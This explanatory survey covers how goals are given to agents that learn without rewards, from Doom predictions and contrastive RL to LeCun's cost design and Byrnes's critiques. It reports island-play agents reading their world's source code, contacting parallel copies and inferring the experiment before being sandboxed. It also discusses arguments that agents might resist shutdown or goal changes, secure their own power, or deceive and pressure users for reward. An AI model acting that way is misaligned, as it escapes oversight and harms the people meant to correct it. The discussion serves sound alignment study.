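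This is weaker evidence for emergence than hide-and-seek, because Baraglia and colleagues supplied the robot's actions and wrote the rule that the program should carry out its prediction. An agent free to choose how to reduce its prediction error could look away instead. *Emergence of Goal-Directed Behaviors* (2025) gives the agent more choice. A simulated infant learns what its body normally feels like and plans actions that bring its sensations closer to this. When a sticker appears on its body, it reaches for the sticker, though it gets no reward for doing so.

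Even if helping did emerge this way, it would depend on what the agent had seen people do, and the agent would have the same reason to complete a harmful action, such as a burglary, if it had often watched people do that.

### Thirty hours on an island

The agents described so far learned their behaviour during training. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) instead took an already trained language model, kept its weights fixed and gave it no task. They connected Claude Opus 4.7, running in the coding assistant Claude Code, to a body on a simulated island with hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The model observed the island as text and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw objects. Thirteen copies each spent thirty hours there alone. Every hour the island reset and the model lost its conversation history, but it kept a folder of notes.

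The agents built towers, climbed, drew figures on the ground with cubes and tested how objects moved. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the highest point. One spelled its name, used the ring as a basketball hoop and set up cubes as bowling pins. Another made a different figure on the ground every hour for 25 hours, including a butterfly and a sailboat. A third claimed a record of 50 juggling catches, then found from the timings that the cube had never really left its hands and withdrew the claim. Cloos and colleagues call this play because the agents made up rules, repeated activities with variations, used objects for make-believe and were not strongly attached to their goals. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

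The agents also learned things they could use later. To test this, the researchers gave each agent an hour on a new island with a specific goal and compared it with otherwise identical agents whose notes were empty.

| One-hour test | After thirty hours | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of objects placed on the Spire | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Agents that built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
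| Agents that threw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 | Fewer than half |
| Tallest tower | Similar | Similar |

The island has enough cubes for two five-block towers, and an agent can make more by throwing the rock hard. When the researchers deleted every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its results on the other tests stayed the same. Six agents discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. The researchers hadn't known about this effect, which an AI coding assistant had added when it wrote the island's code.

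Some notes were wrong. One agent recorded as "verified" that jumping was useless for climbing and advised its later self not to waste time on it. It never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours, although jumping worked for the other agents. The agent could have discovered its mistake at any time by testing the belief, but the note discouraged it from doing so.

The prompts may have encouraged some of this behaviour. A file in each agent's folder described a character who is curious, gets bored easily and loves exploring, and whenever the agent stopped, an automatic message asked it to continue doing whatever it wanted. Five further runs with a shorter prompt and no character description showed no clear difference in the range of activities, so the description doesn't seem necessary. It isn't sufficient either, because agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received it and did far less.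 Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and as a group they spent more of their time resting or tidying their files. The hourly restarts also mattered, since agents that ran for several hours without one often fell into idle loops.

These differences suggest that the behaviour depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Opus 4.7 had already learned from vast amounts of human writing and from rewards, which may have favoured curiosity or initiative. Bowling, constellations and memorials come from human culture. Cloos and colleagues reply that replaying memorised examples can't explain everything, because the agents learned facts about an island they had never seen. That is a good argument about the mid-jump throw, but it doesn't explain why the agents took up bowling. The study shows what one trained model does when nobody gives it a task, not what an agent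 would do if it had never had human data or rewards.

The agents also explored beyond the island. In early runs, some read the source code that defined their world, and some found other copies running in parallel and began interacting with them. Others worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and started writing notes about what it was testing. Cloos and colleagues then sandboxed each agent so that it could reach only its own island. They suggest developing play alongside existing safety methods, with extra monitoring, and argue that a car on the road or a robot in a factory shouldn't improvise.

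## How can an agent that learned without a reward be given a goal?

The agents on the island chose their own activities because nobody had given them a task. Designers usually want an agent to do something specific, even if it has only explored or learned to predict. They can specify the goal after training, for example with a picture of the desired result or a single demonstration, or they can build a permanent cost function into the agent from the start.

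### Putting weights on predictions

Many games show the player numbers such as health and ammunition. An agent can learn how its actions will change these numbers without knowing which changes are good. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, trained an agent to do this in a scenario based on Doom, where monsters attack the player in a maze. For each of 256 possible actions, a network predicts the changes in ammunition, health and kills at six moments, from 1 to 32 steps ahead. The agent then takes the action

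$$a = \arg\max_{a}\; g \cdot F(o, a, g)$$

where $F$ is the list of predicted changes and $g$ is a list of weights that expresses the goal. The network also receives $g$ as an input, since what happens over the next 32 steps depends on what the agent will be trying to do. Training uses no reward. It reduces the squared difference between the predicted changes and the real ones, so the signal is world-checked.

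Suppose the network predicts that shooting will use 0.4 units of ammunition and gain one kill, while picking up a health kit will gain one unit of health. With weights of 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills, shooting scores 0.8 and the health kit 0.5, so the agent shoots. If the weights are changed to 1 for ammunition, 1 for health and −1 for kills, shooting scores −1.4 and the health kit 1 on the same predictions, so the agent picks up the health kit.

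Dosovitskiy and Koltun compared an agent trained with one fixed set of weights with an agent whose weights were chosen at random between −1 and 1 for each training game. The table shows averages at the end of a game. Health can be below zero if the agent took heavy damage in its last step.

| Weights in the test (ammunition, health, kills) | Health, fixed weights in training | Kills, fixed weights in training | Health, random weights in training | Kills, random weights in training |
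|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 97.0 | 33.6 | 94.3 | 28.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | −3.7 | 11.5 | 70.9 | 24.6 |
| 1, 1, −1 | −2.0 | 0.0 | 83.6 | 0.0 |

The first row uses the fixed weights from training, and there the agent trained with random weights did nearly as well as the agent trained with fixed weights. It did far better with the other two goals. When given the pacifist weights, the agent trained with fixed weights stopped killing but didn't survive.

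Both agents killed fewer monsters when the goal included only kills than when it also gave weight to ammunition and health. The predictions reach only 32 steps ahead, which is less than four seconds of play, so an agent whose goal includes only kills gains little by saving ammunition for later. The agent with fixed training ended the kills-only games with 0.3 units of ammunition on average, compared with 83.4 under the broader goal. Designers who want many kills therefore have to include other measurements in the goal and know which ones to choose.

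They also have to choose the measurements before training. This agent doesn't predict what happens to bystanders, so no set of weights can give it the goal of sparing them.

### Showing the agent the result

A picture of the desired result can specify a goal without a list of measurements. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm one observation of its goal, such as a block lying in the left-hand bin. The arm received no reward, demonstrations or easier goals to practise on.

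Their method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two encoders. One turns a state $s$ and an action $a$ into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible later state into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training takes a moment from the agent's records, a state $s^+$ that the agent reached some steps afterwards, and several decoy states from elsewhere in the records. It then maximises

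$$\log \frac{e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s^+)}}{\sum_j e^{\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(s_j)}}$$

where the sum covers the real later state and the decoys. With three decoys and equal scores, the fraction is 1/4, and training raises it by making the real later state score higher. The score for a goal $g$, $\phi(s,a)\cdot\psi(g)$, then estimates how much more often the agent reaches $g$ after that action than it does in general, on a logarithmic scale. If the agent is in the goal state 1% of the time overall but 8% of the time after a certain action, the score is $\ln 8$, or about 2.1. The policy learns to choose actions with high scores.

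The contrastive agent reached a single hard goal in each of three robot tasks, although Liu and colleagues had expected it to fail. They expected this because the agent has no data from which to estimate the score until it first reaches the goal, and nothing in the method obviously encourages exploration. On average, the agent first put a lid on a box after 3,197 attempts, moved the block into the bin after 9,329 and pushed a peg into a hole after 15,895. Random actions never solved any of the tasks in 75 million steps each. Before its first success, the agent learned to move its hand, then to nudge objects and then to pick them up. It also did things with no clear connection to the goal, such as punching the lid until it flipped over.

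Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, explain where the exploration comes from. Under a simplifying assumption about what the encoders have learned, they prove that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \psi(s_t)\cdot\psi(g)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. The agent therefore behaves as if it received a reward for being in states whose encodings resemble the goal's. At first the encoder gives all states similar encodings, so everywhere looks promising. When the agent visits a region and doesn't find the goal, training has to tell the states there apart. What they have in common with the goal is no help with this, and it gradually disappears from their encodings. The region stops attracting the agent, which moves on. Once the agent finds the goal, training makes the states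 along the successful path more like it, and the agent keeps returning.

This pattern also appeared in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. The states that the agent visited most became less similar to the goal before its first successes and more similar afterwards. This happened even when the agent used a table with a separate list of numbers for each state instead of a neural network. When the table held only a single similarity score for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as much experience. The exploration therefore seems to depend on describing states by short lists of numbers, rather than on using a neural network.

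The explanation also shows what can go wrong. Bastankhah and colleagues altered the encodings in one patch of a maze to match the goal's. The agent often detoured to the patch, even on runs that ended at the real goal. But the same kind of intervention can make an agent safer. When the researchers gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's encoding, the agent avoided that room and found another route. To use this method, designers must know which states are dangerous and be able to find their encodings.

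A picture of a result also doesn't show how to reach it. Liu and colleagues trained the block-moving agent several times from different random starting weights. One version pushed the block against the wall of its bin and flicked it across, while another lifted it and set it down gently. Both methods produce the result in the picture, but if the block were glass, the designers would care which one the agent learned.

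Agents with deeper networks can learn more ways to reach a goal. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) trained contrastive agents with up to 1,024 layers, where earlier work mostly used between two and five. Deeper networks performed 2 to 5 times better than four-layer networks in robot-arm tasks, and more than 50 times better in some tasks with a simulated humanoid. The humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target with four layers, but walked there upright with 16. When a wall blocked the way, a 64-layer agent collapsed in front of it, while a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it.

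These gains required the deep agent to gather its own experience. When a deep network learned only from data collected by a shallow one, it did as badly as a shallow learner, and in tests on fixed datasets the extra layers helped little. The training objective was the same at every depth, so designers who had watched the 16-layer agent walk would have had no warning that a deeper one would climb the wall, even if they were relying on that wall to keep the agent in.

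### Supplying a reward after training

Some goals, such as moving forward quickly with one hand raised, don't correspond to a single final state. A reward function can describe them, but training a new policy for each reward is slow. Forward-backward representations separate the part of the calculation that depends on the reward from the part that doesn't. Let $M(s' \mid s,a)$ be how often the agent can expect to visit state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The value of the action under any reward $r$ is then

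$$Q_r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} M(s' \mid s,a)\, r(s')$$

Suppose one way of behaving in the house leads to eight visits to the kitchen and two to the cupboard, and another leads to one visit to the kitchen and nine to the workbench. If designers give one point for each visit to the kitchen, the first is worth 8 and the second 1. If they later reward visits to the workbench instead, the values become 0 and 9, and the agent doesn't need to learn anything new.

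There are too many states and policies to store $M$ as a table. The method therefore approximates it with a forward network $F$, which describes where an action leads, and a backward network $B$, which describes the states that the agent might reach. Designers attach rewards to a sample of $n$ stored states, and the system averages them into a task vector:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r(s_i)\,B(s_i)$$

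The policy has already learned how to behave for many values of $z$. A single goal state $g$ also gives a task vector, $B(g)$, and a demonstration gives the average of $B$ over its states.

This compression can lose distinctions that matter to the designers. If $B$ gave the kitchen and the workbench the same encoding, and both were equally common in the sample, a reward for either would produce the same vector, and the agent couldn't distinguish the two goals even though the designers' reward function was correct.

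The training also has little basis for deciding which behaviours to learn well, which it must do because the vectors have limited length. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, addresses this problem for a simulated human body that has 69 controls and falls over easily, so undirected exploration would rarely produce anything useful. The researchers added 29 hours of motion-capture recordings of people walking, dancing and doing everyday activities. The recordings contained positions but no actions or task labels. Another network learned to distinguish the recorded movements from the agent's own, and the policy received an extra reward for movements that this network couldn't tell from human ones.

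The resulting model, Meta Motivo, earned 61% as much reward as agents that a standard algorithm had trained separately on each of 45 tasks. A larger version reached 72%. The smaller model needed about 12 seconds for a new task, including the time to carry it out.

Fifty people also compared video clips of Meta Motivo and the specialised agents. They judged that both solved a similar number of the reward tasks, although the specialised agents had earned more reward. They found Meta Motivo's movements more human-like in 83% of cases and the specialised agents' movements more natural in 4%. A reward for moving forward doesn't penalise flailing arms, but learning from the recordings discouraged such movements without anyone having to write a rule against them. The recordings also limited what the model could do. Tirinzoni and colleagues report that it struggles with movements far from those in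 the recordings, such as moving along the ground, and that it can't handle objects.

A reward function is also an awkward way for most people to give instructions. *OMG* (2026) presents a system for turning speech, audio or human movements into robot motion. It points out that models like Meta Motivo work close to the level of individual movements. Something else has to translate what a person wants into a form these models can use.

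### Inferring the goal from one demonstration

Showing the agent what to do is often easier than writing a reward, but a demonstration includes steps that matter only because they lead to the goal. Suppose a demonstrator spends eight steps in a corridor and then two in the kitchen. If the two places are equally common in the training data and have distinct encodings, the averaged task vector gives the corridor four times the weight of the kitchen, so an agent that follows it will stand in the corridor.

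Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026), in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, prove that forward-backward imitation can choose the wrong policy even if it has learned the best policy for every reward. Their alternative is to ask which goal would make the demonstration likely. If $\tau$ is the demonstration and $r_g$ is the reward for reaching goal $g$, then

$$p(g \mid \tau) \propto p(g)\, \frac{e^{\sum_t r_g(s_t, a_t)}}{Z_g}$$

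The number $Z_g$ is large for goals that are easy to reach. For example, almost every route through the building passes through the corridor, so being there is weak evidence that somebody wanted to be. Stopping in the kitchen is stronger evidence because fewer routes end there.

The agent learns to infer goals from behaviour by using its own attempts as training data. It picks places it has rarely visited as goals, tries to reach them with contrastive reinforcement learning, and trains a second network to guess from each attempt which goal it was pursuing. After training, it watches one demonstration, guesses the goal and goes there.

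This method worked better than forward-backward imitation in all the environments tested, but not only because of how it inferred the goal. When both agents simply took the last state of the demonstration as the goal, the forward-backward agent still did much worse, so it was also less skilled at reaching goals. The tests also suited the new method, since most of the demonstrators were themselves agents trained to reach a goal state. The new method also did better at imitating a simulated ant that had learned to run, jump or flip, but for these tasks the goals first had to be extended to include the speed and rotation of the ant's body.

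The designers no longer have to name the goal, but they still decide what kinds of goal the agent can consider. For example, an agent that represents goals only as final positions can watch somebody carry a full cup slowly across a room and learn where the cup should go, but it may spill the cup on the way.

### LeCun's built-in cost

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed a different arrangement in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), in which the agent plans using a world model that learns by prediction. The agent tries to minimise an intrinsic cost, a single number for how uncomfortable its situation is. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, the part that calculates this cost is hard-wired, while a critic learns to predict the cost's future values. The agent can therefore learn which situations will lead to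 discomfort, but learning can't change what it finds uncomfortable.

LeCun suggests that the cost could rise with physical damage or a low battery and fall when the agent stands up, meets something new or sees people nearby enjoying themselves. LeCun thinks the rule for calculating the cost must stay fixed, because otherwise the agent's behaviour could drift. A fixed rule addresses a weakness of the agents described earlier that learned their preferences from experience and came to like grey walls, but somebody has to write the rule correctly before training starts.

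Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that nobody knows how to give such an agent a goal that won't lead it to resist people. Some of the terms LeCun suggests for the agent's cost function would give a capable agent reasons to resist. An agent that wants a charged battery, and realises that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. A curious agent has a reason to stop people from limiting what it can explore. Removing these terms wouldn't be enough, because an agent that wants to design a better solar cell also benefits from staying switched on and having more resources.

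The kinder terms have a different problem, which is that no simple sensor detects joy. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to calculate them, so Byrnes guesses at a method. People could rate video frames for how happy or distressed the humans in them look, and a network could learn to predict the ratings. Designers would then freeze this network and make its output part of the cost. Byrnes points out that an agent with this cost might get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and giving them heroin, so that they constantly thanked it.

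The frozen network would have to evaluate scenes unlike any that people had rated, and the critic plans unlike any that the agent had tried. The agent's search for low-cost situations makes both problems worse. If some odd texture in a video causes the network to give a mistakenly high happiness score, the agent may find that texture and play the video on a loop. The maze agent's detours to the altered patch show the same weakness on a small scale, although the researchers had planted that error.

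One reply is that the cost would receive the world model's summary of the situation instead of raw video, and this summary might represent people's wellbeing more directly. Byrnes answers that the world model keeps learning, so the meaning of its summaries could shift while the cost stayed frozen. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* accepts that there is a problem and proposes architectural changes that might solve it.

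LeCun sees safety as an engineering task, as it is for aircraft and cars, and thinks people can't do much of it before they have a working design. He also argues that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire to dominate. Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on such a desire, because the agent seeks control only as a means to whatever its cost function rewards. The comparison with aircraft is stronger for faults that show up in tests and do limited damage than for an agent that behaves well until it has the power to do otherwise.

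Byrnes agrees that a good cost function is possible in principle, since something in most human brains produces kindness. So the objection shows that LeCun's sketch leaves out the hardest part, not that the design can't work.

### The "Era of Experience" dispute

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed that future agents should learn mainly from their own long-term interaction with the world. The agents' rewards would come from measurements, such as heart rate, sleep and steps walked for an agent helping somebody get fitter. The user's feedback would adjust which measurements count, so a small amount of human input could guide a lot of learning.

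In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes agrees that powerful AI will probably learn in roughly this way, but argues that no one yet knows how to make it follow instructions or care about people. If the reward includes positive feedback from users, an agent can increase its reward by pleasing them, but also by deceiving or pressuring them.

Defenders of the proposal can answer that a young agent can't pressure anyone, so it will earn good feedback only by being helpful, and by the time it becomes powerful it may value helpfulness for its own sake. That is possible, but the same early experience is also consistent with an agent that values the feedback and has so far found only honest ways to get it. The experiments on reward-seeking described earlier had to change what models believed about their grader to distinguish such motives.

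People disagree partly because they have different systems in mind. Byrnes expects developers to keep fixing visible faults in current language models, such as lying and cheating, in the usual way, by noticing them and retraining. The concern is about later systems in which reinforcement learning plays a much larger part.

### Using what a language model already knows

A designer could also leave out motives and use a predictive model only to answer questions. Byrnes's *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) proposed this for models trained entirely on prediction. Developers would fix the training data in advance, freeze the model after training and ask only hypothetical questions, such as how somebody might design a better solar cell if no advanced AI existed. A model trained on human writing would have learned what people normally mean by a better solar cell, which would be hard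 to express in a new reward function. But it would predict what people would say, including their mistakes. Byrnes suggested marking some training documents as reliable and then asking for an answer of that kind. According to a later note on the post, Byrnes no longer finds the approach promising.

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues tried to get a model's own judgements out of it in a different way, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method gives a model a set of questions and lets it choose the labels, such as whether each proposed answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It looks for the set of labels with the highest value of

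$$\alpha \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, D_{-i}) \;-\; I(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $D_{-i}$ is all the other examples with their labels. The first part, mutual predictability, is high when the model can predict each label from the other labeled examples. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. Without $I(D)$, the model could get a high score by giving every example the same label. The search starts from a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, usually keeping changes that improve the score. The model then trains on the resulting labels.

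Random labels score badly because seeing some of them doesn't help the model guess the others. Labels that consistently mark correct answers score well, provided the model can recognise correctness. The signal still comes from the model checking itself, and the method can only sharpen a distinction that the model already makes.

Training on these labels worked about as well as training on correct labels when the task was checking mathematics answers or judging whether statements were true. It worked better than training on labels from paid workers when the task was judging which of two replies was more helpful. The model also learned to guess the gender of a blog post's author with about 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people. Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the assistant did better than one whose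 reward model had learned from human labels.

The method failed when nothing in the data pointed to what the designers wanted. Wen and colleagues tested it with an invented user who prefers poems that mention the sun. The model could easily have detected the word, but its labels matched this preference no better than chance, because the poems gave no sign that the sun mattered. When several distinctions would make the labels predictable, the method tends to find the one most salient to the model. That may be quality when the designers want quality, but when they want truth, the model might instead label claims by what most people believe, and those labels would be wrong on questions that most people get wrong.

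### How much do people have to supply?

If the agent in the house is equally likely to be sent to any of the four places, someone has to give it at least 2 bits of information to tell it which one to visit. As in the example of the unmarked doors, the agent can't get this information by predicting better. The methods differ in when people supply the information and how much they must decide beforehand.

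| Method | What people supply | What they can check | How they can change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on predictions | A list of measurements before training, then a weight for each | The weights and the predicted effects of each action | Change the weights |
| Picture of the result | One observation | Which states the agent encodes as similar to the goal | Give a new picture, possibly with more training |
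| Reward after training | Rewards for a sample of states, and human recordings for Meta Motivo | The reward function, but not easily the task vector | Calculate a new vector |
| One demonstration | The demonstration and a range of possible goals | The inferred goal, before the agent acts | Correct the inferred goal or give another demonstration |
| Built-in cost | The whole cost function before training | Hand-written terms, but not easily learned ones | Redesign the cost and probably retrain |
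| Unsupervised elicitation | The questions and rules of consistency | The labels | Correct some labels and retrain |

A short instruction is enough only when earlier choices have given it a meaning. Three weights can control the Doom agent because its designers picked three useful measurements. Wen and colleagues' model could label helpful replies without examples because it had been trained on a great deal of human writing about what is helpful. When the user had a preference that the model would not predict, even one labelled poem would have given it information that it couldn't get from its own predictions.

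The methods that are easiest to correct keep the goal separate from the knowledge used to pursue it. Designers can change the Doom agent's goal weights without affecting its predictions, and they can inspect an inferred goal and reject it before the agent acts. LeCun's design also separates the cost function from the world model, but it makes the cost function permanent. This stops the agent from rewriting its own goals but also makes it harder for people to fix mistakes in them.

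Correction was easy in these experiments partly because the agents couldn't anticipate it. The Doom agent looks less than four seconds ahead, and none of its measurements depends on whether somebody is about to change its weights. An agent that planned over months and could predict such a change would also predict that the change would leave its current goal unfulfilled. By Byrnes's argument, it would then have a reason to prevent the change, even if its designers had made the change simple to carry out.
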